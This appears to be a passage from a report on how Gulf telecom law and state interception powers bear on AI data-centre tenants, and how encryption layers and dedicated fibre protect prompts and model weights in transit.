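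Russia's SORM is the best-known direct-access system. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found it especially open to abuse because the security services did not have to show the carrier any authorisation. Vodafone reported in 2014 that a small number of the countries where it operated required direct access, though it did not name them. American law, by contrast, allows an interception inside a carrier's switching premises to begin only when one of the carrier's employees takes an active step.

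No public document establishes which method the UAE or Saudi Arabia uses. The difference matters to a campus tenant even if the state owns the carrier and its managers are unlikely to refuse an order. If carrier staff handle each order, somebody outside the agency knows that the tenant is a target, and there is a record that an audit or leak could expose. With direct access, the agency could intercept OpenAI's link without sending the carrier an order, so the carrier's honest assurance that it had never received one would not be evidence that the link was private.

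### What an encrypted campus link would yield

The standards suit phone subscribers and internet users best, because each has a number or address for the equipment to match. A campus's ordinary internet connection fits this model reasonably well. If a user sends a question to a chatbot in Abu Dhabi, HI2 would deliver the two internet addresses, the time and the amount of data. HI3 would deliver the packets, with the question still encrypted inside them.

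A leased wavelength or a managed fibre is harder to intercept. The carrier does not read addresses on such a link, so it would probably have to copy the whole channel. At 400 gigabits per second, a full channel carries about 4.3 petabytes a day in each direction. At $20 to $30 per terabyte, hard drives to store one direction might cost roughly $90,000 to $130,000 a day. A handover connection built for phone calls and broadband could not carry this much data, so the agency would have to install recorders at the carrier's exchange or run its own fibre to the building.

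A rich state could afford all this, especially if it knew when a transfer of model weights was due and recorded for only a few minutes. But if the tenant encrypted the data before it reached the carrier's equipment, the agency could not read the recording. The metadata would add little, because the carrier already knows which two buildings the line connects.

If the carrier encrypts the line, however, it can hand over a readable copy of the traffic unless the customer alone controls the keys. Carriers in many countries sell encryption as an extra on leased links, and some customers buy it because they don't want to run the devices themselves.

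An agency that wants readable data can also bypass the carrier and demand it from the company that runs the machines at either end of the connection. This would be much easier for prompts, since the AI service has to decrypt each one to answer it. Interception rules for carriers are therefore only part of the law that matters to a campus.

### The UAE's telecom law

The 2003 law that prevents a campus from running its own public network also governs the authorities' power over the carriers. It gives the authorities several powers they could use to make a carrier build an interception system, but it does not itself require one or set out a procedure for an agency to order one.

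The broadest power allows the regulator's board to give the telecom sector general instructions on grounds of national security or international relations, once the Cabinet has approved them. An older article in the same law gives this power to a committee of three, who represent the offices of the president and vice-president and the Cabinet. A carrier that disobeys the instructions risks a fine of up to 10 million dirhams ($2.7 million) for each violation. The law does not require anyone to publish the instructions, so the detailed interception rules may be in a document that no campus tenant has seen.

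Interception duties may also be in the carriers' licences, but searches have not found the texts of the 2006 licences or the 2026 renewals. MEA Tech Watch does not list interception among the duties in the renewed licences. This is only weak evidence that the licences omit it, since a trade publication's summary of a regulator's announcement would probably leave out a sensitive clause.

There is better evidence that the regulator expects services in the country to be open to interception. DLA Piper's *Telecommunications Laws of the World* (2022), a law firm guide, notes that the regulator has in the past objected to online services that the authorities could not lawfully intercept. The carriers may also block services they believe breach telecom law. The regulator has somewhat relaxed its position on internet calls since the Covid pandemic and published a list of companies that may offer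 them.

#### Permits and inspections

The law's equipment permits give the state more direct control over encryption. Its broad definition of telecom equipment probably covers an encryption device at the end of a leased fibre. Anyone who knowingly connects an unapproved device risks up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 1 million dirhams, or both. A court can also order the device confiscated or destroyed.

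In principle, then, the regulator could refuse to approve a device because it made interception too difficult, but there is no public sign that it has done this to a data centre. Banks and multinational companies in the UAE rely on encrypted links, and in 2016 the regulator confirmed that companies could use virtual private networks (encrypted connections over the internet) to reach their internal systems. Banning encrypted links for AI companies would be hard to reconcile with the country's plans for them.

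Officials can inspect equipment after it is installed. A company that refuses to let them examine a device or enter its premises faces a fine of 50,000 to 1 million dirhams. Selected employees of the regulator also have the status of judicial officers when they investigate breaches of the telecom law, so a tenant probably could not keep them out of a network room by citing its lease. Examining an encryption device would not normally reveal its keys, because well-designed devices store them in a chip that erases them when someone opens the case. The UAE law does not mention keys or passwords.

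#### Protection against eavesdropping

Under the law, anyone who eavesdrops on phone calls without "prior permission from the competent judicial authorities" faces imprisonment, a fine or both. This protection has two weaknesses for a data centre.

The provision covers only phone calls, as it did in the original version of the law, which the UN's intellectual property agency WIPO keeps in English. A different article makes it a crime to illegally copy or disclose the content of any telecom service, with a penalty of up to a year in prison and a fine of up to 1 million dirhams. It applies to carrier employees as well as outsiders, so an engineer who copied a tenant's data for private gain would clearly be at risk. But the article does not specify who can make the copying legal, and it does not mention a judge.

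The term "judicial authorities" may also imply less oversight than a foreign reader would expect. In the UAE the public prosecution is part of the judiciary, and criminal procedure rules have long let a prosecutor monitor communications with the attorney general's approval, without involving a court. The telecom law also does not set out what the State Security service must do before it can listen, although another article gives that service a seat on the committee that plans radio frequencies.

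Carriers may themselves monitor equipment if they reasonably suspect that someone is using it for certain offences. They need approval from the regulator, not from a judge or prosecutor. The offences include using telecom equipment for any "illegal purpose", which could cover almost anything. It is unclear whether monitoring the equipment includes reading the traffic.

### Saudi Arabia's rules

Saudi Arabia's confidentiality rules are more explicit but have similar exceptions. The Basic Law of 1992, which serves as the kingdom's constitution, protects phone calls and other communications from being read or overheard except where legislation allows it. Under the Law of Criminal Procedure, the head of the public prosecution can authorise monitoring to investigate a crime. The order must give reasons and may last up to ten days, though the prosecution can renew it. The Anti-Cyber Crime Law of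 2007 makes it an offence to intercept data on a network without authorisation.

The telecom rules come from the Telecommunications and Information Technology Act of 2022 and the bylaws that the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) issued under it. CST's *Implementing Regulations of the Telecommunications and Information Technology Law* (2022) make each provider responsible for the confidentiality of its users' communications and forbid it to collect or disclose them without the user's consent, "except as permitted by the relevant laws and instructions". The word "instructions" weakens this protection considerably because an instruction may be a letter from an official, whereas a law is normally public.

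The most interesting rule for interception lets CST require a provider to link its online systems or terminal devices to places, systems and equipment that CST chooses, in the form and for the periods that CST decides. The rule does not mention interception, and its ordinary purpose is probably regulatory. CST might want a live feed of network faults, or a connection to a provider's complaints system, which another article encourages. But the wording is not limited to regulatory uses, so it would also cover direct access, such as a cable from a carrier's exchange to a government monitoring room. Nobody outside the government and the carriers can tell from the rule alone how CST uses it.

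Saudi law gives inspectors wider powers than UAE law does. They can examine and seize devices, systems, databases and records used in telecom or information technology services, copy documents and data within their remit, and conduct inspections electronically. CST can also cancel a licence if the provider's activities endanger security or the public interest.

The Saudi rules may cover more of a campus than the UAE's do, because the Saudi Act applies to information technology as well as telecoms, and CST decides how to classify providers. A cloud company that rents out AI processors in Riyadh could therefore be a regulated provider, which CST could ask directly for data, a system link or an inspection. A tenant such as xAI that encrypted its fibre to limit the authorities' access would then have to consider its landlord's licence too.

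### Bahrain's more explicit version

Bahrain, a small neighbour of the UAE and Saudi Arabia, has published the kind of duty that is hard to find in those two countries. According to a translation of its telecom law by Bahrain's Legislation and Legal Opinion Commission (LLOC), every licensed operator must provide the equipment, systems and programs that "allow security organs to have access to the network" for national security. The operator must pay for all of this and keep its service running during the work. If the government declares martial law, it can also take over an operator's network and the staff who run it, with compensation for any damage.

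The regulator set out the details in its 2009 Lawful Access Regulation. The Bahrain Center for Human Rights (2009) objected that the draft legalised surveillance the authorities were already carrying out against activists. Officials at the regulator said operators would have to make significant changes to their core networks. One of them said the subject included the agencies' access to archived data, so the access was likely to cover stored records as well as live traffic.

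The Telecommunications Regulatory Authority's *Individual Internet Exchange License*, a template for companies that run a meeting point for internet providers, defines a "call" as any communication of voice or data, including one between two machines. By this definition, a transfer of model weights from one storage server to another is a call. The company may not use equipment that can record or monitor calls unless the law authorises it, and must help authorised government bodies with investigations into its services. Two of the authority's other templates, the *Individual Mobile Telecommunications License* and the *Individual International Telecommunications Services License*, refer to the same access regulation and contain a similar limit on monitoring equipment.

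Bahrain also requires permission from the public prosecutor's office or a court before anyone taps a conversation or discloses a message. The maximum fine for doing either without permission is 10,000 dinars (about $26,500), a small sum for a government or a large company.

Bahrain's rules show that a Gulf government can publish the basic duty without losing the ability to intercept, so security alone does not explain why the equivalent Emirati documents are hard to find. The rules are not evidence of what e&, du or stc must do. They also do not settle whether the agency has direct access, because "access to the network" could mean a handover interface that the carrier controls or a terminal that the agency controls.

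### Who has to remove the encryption

For a campus tenant, the effect of these rules depends mostly on who encrypted the traffic. A carrier that has to deliver readable traffic can be expected to remove its own encryption. It is much less clear that anyone can make the carrier remove the tenant's encryption, or make the tenant hand over the keys.

The technical standards deal only with the carrier. If the carrier encrypted the traffic, it should deliver a readable copy or, in some versions of the standards, the means to decrypt it. If the customer encrypted the traffic, the carrier delivers it still encrypted. American law is similar. Under the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), a carrier is responsible for decrypting a customer's communication only if it provided the encryption and has the information needed to remove it. CALEA's technical requirements exempt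 private networks, so a company's own link between two American data centres might well fall outside them.

British law goes further by letting the government order a telecom operator to maintain the ability to remove encryption that the operator, or someone acting for it, applied. Under Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA), the authorities can also serve a notice on anyone who holds a key, demanding either the readable data or the key. They usually need a judge's permission. Refusal can lead to two years in prison, or five in cases of national security or child abuse.

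Even without such a statute, a US court can force a company to hand over its encryption keys. In 2013 a federal court ordered Lavabit, a small secure email company, to give the FBI the private keys to its whole service so that agents could monitor one account. The owner resisted, the court fined Lavabit $5,000 a day, and he handed over the keys and closed the business. CALEA's protection for carriers did not help Lavabit because it ran the endpoint, as an AI company does at a campus.

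The UAE's telecom law has no equivalent of the British notice or the American exemption. No clause in it protects a tenant's keys or compels the tenant to surrender them. The Saudi articles on system links, confidentiality and inspections don't settle whether a tenant must surrender its keys either, although the power to seize and examine systems would be a natural starting point for a demand. Prosecutors in both countries might rely on their general powers to gather evidence. How a court would rule is unknown, and a company is unlikely to let such a dispute reach one.

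#### The BlackBerry dispute

The closest thing to a test came in 2010, when the UAE and Saudi governments confronted Research In Motion (RIM), the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry phone. BlackBerry messages travelled encrypted through the local carrier to RIM's computers abroad, so the carrier could copy them but not read them.

RIM offered several services, and the keys were in different hands:

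| Service | Who held the keys | Who could provide readable messages |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise email | The customer's own server and each phone | The customer |
| Consumer email | RIM protected the link, and its servers handled the messages | RIM |
| BlackBerry Messenger, in its standard form | RIM used one key for all phones | RIM |

In 2009, Etisalat sent its BlackBerry customers spyware disguised as an update. On 1 August 2010, the UAE regulator announced it would suspend BlackBerry messaging, email and web browsing from 11 October. It complained that the data left the country immediately and that a foreign company managed it beyond the reach of Emirati law. Around half a million people in the UAE used the service. That same week, Saudi Arabia's regulator ordered the country's three mobile carriers to stop BlackBerry Messenger.

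The UAE also argued that it was asking for nothing unusual. On the day of the announcement, its state news agency, WAM, published *Comparative overview of Telecommunications Regulations in US, UK and UAE* (2010), a long account of what Western governments required. WAM reported that American regulators could penalise a carrier that lacked the ability to intercept, even if no one had yet asked it to, and that British carriers had to cooperate with interception warrants signed by a minister. It also cited a $23,000 American fine for a manufacturer that had sold two-way radios with an illegal voice-scrambling feature.

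The comparison was fair about the carriers' basic duty but weaker as a justification for the UAE's threat. The American rules also exempt carriers from breaking a customer's encryption, and RIM had always insisted that it held no master key for its enterprise customers. RIM could not have given the UAE those customers' messages without redesigning the product.

Saudi Arabia settled first. Messenger stopped for a few hours on 6 August, and within days the regulator let it continue, citing progress towards meeting its requirements. Press reports said that RIM had agreed to put a server in the kingdom. The UAE withdrew its threat on 8 October, three days before the deadline, and said only that the services now complied with its rules. Neither government published the terms.

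RIM maintained throughout that it would not weaken the enterprise service for any country. This is plausible, since it held the keys to Messenger and consumer email and could have satisfied both regulators with access to those. In April 2011 press reports said that the UAE would restrict the enterprise version to companies with at least 20 accounts. If so, the regulator had accepted that it could not read large firms' messages and was trying to stop individuals from getting the same protection.

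The settlement was most likely close to the American rule, under which the provider decrypts what it has encrypted and business customers keep their own keys. This is an inference, because the terms are secret. The two governments threatened to cut off a popular service and waited for the company to make an offer. Neither is known to have gone to court for a key.

A campus tenant has a stronger position than RIM did, because the UAE has spent years courting American AI companies and would embarrass itself by disconnecting one. But the tenant also has more to lose. Leaving the country would have meant losing some phone sales for RIM, whereas an AI company would leave behind a gigawatt of computing power that its users rely on. In a similar dispute, regulators would probably demand prompts from people inside the country, which resemble the messages they wanted in 2010. It would be much harder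 to present a demand for model weights as ordinary law enforcement.

Officials could also press a tenant's local staff to hand over encryption keys. A tenant can keep its master keys in the United States and design its systems so that no employee in Abu Dhabi can export them. Local staff could then truthfully tell an official that they were unable to comply. The machines at the campus still need working keys to decrypt incoming data, so this arrangement protects employees and past traffic better than it protects a machine under the host's physical control.

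### Would a data embassy change the answer?

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, where the host country agrees to apply another country's law to the data. Estonia opened the first in Luxembourg under a 2017 treaty, as a backup for its state records in case of an invasion. In 2018 Bahrain passed a law that lets foreign customers' data in its cloud centres stay under their home country's law.

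Saudi Arabia proposed a more ambitious version in April 2025, when CST published for consultation a draft Global AI Hub Law describing three kinds of hub. A private hub would serve only a foreign government and have privileges similar to an embassy's. An extended hub would belong to a company operating under an agreement with the kingdom and under the foreign country's law. In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would host customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the authorities had approved. The consultation closed in May 2025. It is unclear whether the cabinet has since adopted the law, or in what form.

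If Saudi Arabia enacted a law close to the draft, an American company in an extended hub would be in a much stronger position to resist a demand for its keys, because it could argue that American law applied and that the Saudi authorities should send their request through the American courts. Saudi inspectors would also find it harder to justify entering the building. Much would depend on the agreement between the two governments and on any national security exception, which host states seldom give up entirely.

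A data embassy would strengthen a tenant's legal right to keep its encryption keys, but the tenant would still need to encrypt everything that left the building. Outside, stc would still hold a Saudi licence and its exchanges would still be on Saudi soil, so the state could still order it to copy the light in the fibre. Ordinary embassies have long faced the same risk. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations requires the host to respect a mission's correspondence and lets the mission send messages in cipher, which diplomats do because they don't expect the host to comply.

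### Safeguards and disclosure

Like many other countries, the UAE and Saudi Arabia keep individual interception orders secret and require carriers to cooperate. They differ from the United States and Britain mainly in who approves an interception and in whether anyone outside the government can later find out what happened.

| Country | Who approves an interception | Rule on a customer's own encryption | Outside scrutiny |
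|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | A judicial authority for phone calls, possibly a prosecutor; the telecom law is unclear on data | None in the telecom law | No regular public figures known |
| Saudi Arabia | The head of the public prosecution in criminal cases | Unclear | No regular public figures known |
| United Kingdom | A minister, then a judicial commissioner | Authorities can demand keys from whoever holds them | A commissioner's annual reports and a special tribunal |
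| United States | A judge in criminal cases | The carrier need not remove it, but courts have ordered a service to give up keys | Annual statistics on criminal wiretaps; courts and Congress oversee intelligence work |

British and American safeguards are weaker for foreigners than for residents. Both countries let their intelligence agencies collect the communications of people abroad under broad authorisations, without a separate warrant for each person. A user in Mumbai would gain less than an American from having a question answered in Virginia instead of Abu Dhabi. The stronger argument for the Western systems is that a company can challenge an order before a judge independent of the agency, and sometimes wins.

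American officials have long worried that foreign-owned carriers might give data to foreign governments, a problem that campus tenants now face in the Gulf. WAM reported in 2010 that American officials routinely required foreign-owned mobile carriers to sign security agreements before entering the American market. The carriers had to keep the equipment for domestic calls in the United States, help with surveillance and promise not to give certain data to a foreign government without American approval. A tenant in Abu Dhabi could ask e& for a contract with similar terms, but it would have trouble enforcing them because e& would have to put a customer's interests ahead of those of the state that owns it.

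The carriers publish very little that would help tenants and users judge the risk. Ranking Digital Rights, a research group that scores technology and telecom companies on their published policies, examined the UAE's largest carrier in *e&*, part of its 2026 index. e& scored 21% overall, up from 13% in 2022, and 22% on privacy. Only the Qatari carrier Ooredoo scored lower on privacy. e& improved more than any other telecom company in how it describes its internal governance, with stronger oversight of privacy by its board and managers.

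The researchers found no explanation of how e& handles government demands for users' information, and the company was not open about how long it keeps data. They noted that no Emirati law prevents e& from explaining how it handles orders to block content. They did not say the same about surveillance orders, so e& may be less free to discuss those.

The index measures only what a company publishes, so a carrier could score badly and still treat its customers' data with care. It covers policies in force on 31 August 2025, before e& renewed its licence, and only the company's mobile and home broadband services in the UAE. A campus tenant with a leased fibre would negotiate its own contract and could ask questions that a phone customer cannot. The most useful question would be whether any agency can copy traffic without a carrier employee knowing, though e& may not be allowed to answer it.

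## What encryption and dedicated links protect

Encryption turns a tenant's data into ciphertext, which is unreadable without the key, so it matters less whether an agency copies the traffic. To rely on encryption, the tenant must control the keys and the machines at both ends of the connection. An AI company can usually arrange this when it moves data between its own clusters.

### How two sites agree on a key

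Suppose a company wants to send a file between its servers in Abu Dhabi and Virginia. The servers need a shared secret key, but they have to agree on it over a line the carrier may be recording.

The servers in Abu Dhabi and Virginia begin with a key exchange. The most common method uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them together, and a public starting point *G*. The Abu Dhabi server picks a very large random number *a*, adds together *a* copies of *G*, and sends the result, *aG*. The Virginia server does the same with its own number *b* and sends *bG*. Each server then multiplies the point it received by its own number, so both end up with *abG*. The carrier has seen *aG* and *bG*, but to get *abG* it would have to work out *a* or *b*. On a curve of the usual 256-bit size, the best published method for doing so takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than any computer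 can perform.

A key exchange alone does not prove who is at the other end. The carrier could agree on one key with the server in Abu Dhabi and another with the server in Virginia, then read everything as it passed the data along. To prevent this, each server signs its messages with a long-term private key, and the other server checks the signature against a certificate. A company that runs both ends can issue its own certificates, so it does not depend on an outside authority that could be tricked into issuing a false one.

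Finally, both servers turn the shared secret into session keys, which they use to encrypt and decrypt the file and replace often. The usual cipher is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. The sender also gives each piece of data a check value that only a holder of the key can calculate, so the receiver can reject anything the carrier has altered.

The servers delete *a*, *b* and the old session keys after use. If an official seized the Abu Dhabi server a year later and extracted its long-term key, he could pose as the server but could not decrypt recordings of past transfers. Engineers call this forward secrecy.

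### Four layers of encryption

A tenant can encrypt at several layers of the network, and many use more than one. The choice of layers determines which part of the route the encryption covers and what the carrier can still see.

#### TLS sessions

A TLS session encrypts data in software on one machine and decrypts it in software on the other, so the data stays encrypted across the campus network, the meet-me room and every carrier on the route. If the tenant runs both machines, it holds all the keys. In a chatbot session, the user's device holds the keys at one end. The AI company may hold them at the other, or it may use a delivery network such as Cloudflare, which receives web traffic for other companies and normally decrypts it before passing it on.

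TLS encrypts data over the longest part of its route but hides the least information about the traffic. Any carrier that routes the packets can see both machines' IP addresses and the size and timing of what they send.

#### IPsec tunnels

IPsec usually runs between two gateways, one at the edge of each site. The sending gateway encrypts the entire packet, including its addresses, and wraps it in a new packet that shows only the gateways' addresses. A carrier can see how much data a site in Abu Dhabi sent to one in Virginia, and when, but not which servers were involved. Whoever administers the gateways controls the keys. The tunnel can cross the public internet and any number of carriers' networks without the carriers' help.

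The main drawback of IPsec has been speed. In an older article, Cisco explained that IPsec throughput peaked well below the capacity of Cisco's routers, especially with small packets, and that the company had added MACsec to its products for customers with 40- and 100-gigabit links. Gateways have since become faster, and a tenant can run several in parallel, so for an AI company the drawback is now mostly cost.

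IPsec also leaves the data readable between the server and the gateway. At Stargate UAE, this stretch is inside the building of the landlord, G42, so a tenant that wanted to keep its data from both G42 and the carrier would need to use TLS inside the tunnel.

#### MACsec

MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames between two network ports. According to Nokia's router manual, it encrypts the frame's contents and network tags but leaves the hardware addresses of the sender and receiver in clear text. On a line with one customer, these addresses identify only the two routers at the ends. The carrier can still measure the length and timing of the frames. Rambus, a chip designer, says MACsec also numbers the packets, so an attacker cannot record a valid frame and send it again later.

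Each MACsec connection protects only one link. If traffic crosses five links and the operator forgets to encrypt one, the traffic is readable on that link, as Technium's *The Fabric Explained* points out. It is also readable inside every router that joins two protected links. This is less of a problem on a leased wavelength, because the carrier's optical equipment passes the frames through unchanged, so a single protected link can run from the tenant's router in Abu Dhabi to another of its routers thousands of kilometres away.

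The tenant's staff can load the same secret key into both routers before the line opens. The routers then don't need elliptic curves to agree on a key, so there is no public key exchange to attack. However, this setup lacks forward secrecy. The routers encrypt each new session key with the preloaded key and send it over the line, so someone who recorded the traffic and later extracted the preloaded key could read the whole recording.

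#### Optical-layer encryption

The lowest-layer option is to encrypt inside the terminal that turns data into light. The terminal scrambles the whole bit stream, including the filler it sends when there is no data, so an observer on the fibre can see that a channel is on and how fast it runs but cannot tell a busy hour from an idle one. This removes most of what an observer could learn from traffic patterns. Encryption at higher layers hides those patterns only if the sender adds padding.

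Encrypting an optical link adds negligible delay. Adva Security (2024), which sells the equipment, says the delay is a matter of nanoseconds and that one device can protect the combined traffic of many connections with AES. The protection ends at the next optical terminal, which decrypts the data back to the form it had before it entered the link.

The operator of an optical terminal normally holds the encryption keys, which is a problem for a tenant whose carrier runs the optics. Some manufacturers provide a separate login for the encryption settings, so that the customer can manage the keys while the carrier manages the rest. The carrier still installs the terminal's software, so the customer has to trust that the carrier has not tampered with it.

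### What a dedicated link adds

A dedicated link takes the tenant's traffic off the public internet, so outsiders can't use the link to send packets to the tenant's routers, flood it with junk or divert the traffic by announcing false routes. The traffic also avoids the carrier's shared routers, which an intruder is more likely to have broken into than a simple optical amplifier.

A dedicated link alone does not keep data secret from the carrier, which still owns the fibre, ducts and buildings along the route. An unencrypted dedicated link may even be easier to spy on than an internet connection, because the carrier's records show exactly which fibre strand belongs to the tenant, and that strand carries no one else's traffic. On an internet connection, an agency has to separate the tenant's packets from everyone else's.

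#### Dark fibre and managed fibre

With dark fibre, the tenant installs its own encryptors and optical terminals, so its data is encrypted before it enters the carrier's duct. The carrier can measure the light's brightness and count its wavelengths. On the way to Kalba, the tenant could rent space in the carrier's hut for its own amplifier or let the carrier run one. The data stays secret either way, because amplifiers do not decode the light.

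With managed fibre, the carrier runs the terminal that turns the tenant's data into light. If the tenant relies on the carrier for encryption, the data enters that terminal unencrypted, and the carrier could copy it there for its own use or for the authorities.

The tenant can protect the contents of its traffic by turning on MACsec in its own router. The carrier's terminal then receives only ciphertext, and the contents are as safe as they would be on dark fibre. The carrier can still tell how busy the line is at any moment, because its terminal normally counts the frames that pass through it. It would not have this information if the tenant used dark fibre with optical-layer encryption.

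Dark fibre improves secrecy greatly over a managed line if the tenant does not encrypt its own traffic, but only modestly if it does. e& advertises "best-in-class security" for its AI network but does not specify whether it encrypts its managed fibre or who would hold the keys. Until a contract settles this, a tenant should assume that e& could read any traffic that reaches it unencrypted.

The table compares the controls, assuming that the tenant holds the keys and that MACsec and optical-layer encryption run over a dedicated link.

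| Does it stop... | TLS | IPsec | MACsec | Optical-layer encryption | Dedicated link alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the carrier from reading the contents? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| the landlord from reading them on the campus network? | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| the carrier from seeing which machines communicate? | No | Yes, except the gateways | Yes, except the routers | Yes | No |
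| the carrier from seeing packet sizes and timing? | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| strangers on the internet from reaching or diverting the traffic? | No | No | Yes, through the link | Yes, through the link | Yes |
| someone from recording the traffic and decrypting it years later? | With post-quantum key exchange | With post-quantum key exchange | With a preloaded key that stays secret | Depends on the device's key exchange | No |
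| an intruder on a machine at either end from reading the data? | No | No | No | No | No |
| anyone from cutting the line? | No | No | No | No | No |

### A checkpoint on its way to Virginia

Suppose OpenAI wants to move a five-terabyte checkpoint from Abu Dhabi to a data centre in Virginia. It has leased a 400-gigabit wavelength on managed fibre to the coast and similar capacity on the cables beyond. OpenAI has not published how it does this, so the example shows what a careful tenant could do:

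1. The storage servers encrypt the file with a new random AES key. A processor core can encrypt a few gigabytes per second, so a hundred cores would finish in well under a minute. The servers then lock this file key with a master key that staff have already installed in protected hardware at both sites.
2. The servers open a thousand or so TLS sessions to Virginia and send part of the file through each. Someone who copied the traffic on the campus network would get ciphertext inside ciphertext.
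3. The border router adds MACsec and passes the frames to the carrier's terminal in the meet-me room. From there to Kalba, the carrier sees two hardware addresses and a burst of about five terabytes in 100 seconds.
4. The light leaves the UAE by undersea cable, either eastwards through Asia and across the Pacific or westwards through Egypt and Europe. If the tenant changes carriers at an intermediate city, the MACsec protection may end at a router there and start again on the next link. Anyone who controls that router can now see the servers' internet addresses, but TLS and the file encryption still protect the contents.
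5. The Virginia servers end the TLS sessions and store the file, still encrypted. They unlock the file key only when someone needs to load the checkpoint.

The carrier learns when a large transfer took place and roughly how big it was. To read the checkpoint, it would have to defeat three layers of encryption, the innermost of which uses a master key that was never sent over the line. Attacking the Abu Dhabi servers would be far easier, because they held the checkpoint in readable form before it was encrypted.

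### How encryption fails in practice

Spies seldom need to break a good cipher, because they can usually find a mistake in how someone has used it.

The most obvious mistake for a campus tenant would be to leave its encryption keys with the wrong party, which can happen even if the tenant never buys encryption from the carrier. Many companies let a carrier manage the router on their own premises, and MACsec on such a router protects their traffic from everyone except the carrier. Copies of keys also end up in backups and in the central software that engineers use to configure hundreds of devices. OpenAI and Oracle would each need to know whose staff can log in to the encryptors at Stargate UAE.

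Faulty or sabotaged equipment is harder to notice because it appears to work normally. The best-known case is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought in 1970. They sold weakened machines to more than 120 governments, with Saudi Arabia among the largest customers. In 2015 the American company Juniper found that someone had inserted code into its firewalls that could let an eavesdropper decrypt their IPsec tunnels. Part of the change had been there for about three years.

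Programming errors are more common than sabotage. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its researchers used an AI model to search several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code on which many products depend, and found errors that could let attackers break the encryption. A tenant can limit the damage by using different suppliers for different layers, so that one faulty device or library does not expose the data. Cisco, the network supplier for Stargate UAE, would be an obvious choice for one layer there, but it is unclear whether its routers will sit at the campus border.

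Network operators do not always encrypt their links. WWT, an American technology services company, says the industry has long assumed that core backbone links are inherently secure. It also notes that many carrier routers lacked the hardware to encrypt at full speed. Google made a similar assumption about the private fibre between its data centres. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that British and American intelligence had been copying traffic from those links, and Google sped up its work to encrypt them.

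A link can also lose its encryption later. Some routers have a setting that lets traffic through unencrypted if the two ends fail to agree on keys. This keeps the line running during a key problem, but a hostile carrier could block the key messages to make the link send readable data. Encryption can also be lost when a cable breaks and traffic moves to a backup route without MACsec, and engineers may not check for this once the connection is back. TLS and file encryption would still protect the data in both cases, which is a good reason to use them even on a line that seems private.

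None of the four layers protects prompts or weights on the machines that process them unencrypted. An intruder with an administrator's password can copy them on those machines, or send them out through an encrypted session that the carrier cannot inspect.

### Recording traffic to decrypt it later

An eavesdropper who hopes to decrypt traffic later can store it cheaply. At the hard-drive prices in the last section, storing the five-terabyte transfer would cost $100 to $150. The copy has to include the key exchange at the start of each session, which takes up only a few kilobytes. If he later finds a way to recover *a* or *b* from the exchange, he can calculate the session keys and decrypt the rest.

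Until recently, a quantum computer was the expected way to do this. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large one could break both elliptic curves and RSA, an older method that relies on the difficulty of factoring huge numbers. No such machine exists yet. It would weaken AES much less, because the best known quantum attack in effect halves the key length, and a 256-bit key would still be far too long to guess.

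#### Post-quantum key exchange in 2026

The remedy is to replace the key exchange with one that resists quantum computers, mainly ML-KEM, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One server sends a public key, the other uses it to encrypt a random secret, and only the first can decrypt it. ML-KEM's security relies on certain hidden patterns being extremely hard to find in lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

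Most websites and browsers that have switched to post-quantum encryption use a hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic curve, so an eavesdropper has to break both. Cloudflare's *Prepping for post-quantum* (2025) puts the ML-KEM exchange at 2,272 bytes, compared with 64 for the elliptic curve alone. The extra data is negligible in a transfer of five terabytes.

Adoption has been quick on the web. InfoQ (2026) reported that by March 2026 more than 60% of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare used the hybrid, and GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) gives a figure of 73% of human connections in December. These figures cover visits to websites, so they are a rough guide to how chatbot prompts travel, but they don't measure links between data centres.

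IPsec has moved more slowly to post-quantum encryption. Cloudflare was still testing its post-quantum version with a closed group in March. It has since opened it to all customers and confirmed that it works with equipment from Cisco and Fortinet, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*. MACsec with a preloaded 256-bit key doesn't need the upgrade. Whether an optical encryptor needs it depends on the manufacturer and the device's age, so a tenant has to ask.

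Signatures and certificates are further behind, and GeekRadar notes that the connections it counts still use the older kind to prove identity. This does not expose recorded traffic, because an attacker has to forge a signature while the connection is being set up, and forging one later would not help them read the recording.

#### What AI systems found in the ciphers

Three sets of results in 2026 bear on these methods, and the latest may be serious.

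In July, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES-128, which scrambles data in seven rounds instead of the full ten. The attack requires the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of the attacker's choosing. A 400-gigabit line would take about 30,000 times the age of the universe to carry that much data, so the attack does not threaten a campus link.

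On 30 November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM. It alarmed people because everyone is moving to ML-KEM. But CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reported that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the lowest security levels.

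The panel expects others to improve the attack and does not know whether those improvements will ever endanger the standard. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods, choosing the highest security level available and using hybrids. A tenant that controls both ends of a link can take all three steps on its own.

Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up the same move. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography now in use, but it did not specify which. Officials added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Nolan reported in *‘This isn’t over’* (2026).

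Cryptographers disagree about how much to infer from the advisory. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure most connections that lack ML-KEM, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought (Valsorda, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). His main evidence is a list of algorithms that the NSA wants operators to look for in their systems, which includes those curves but omits RSA and some larger curves. He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the NSA mentioned no breakthrough in quantum hardware.

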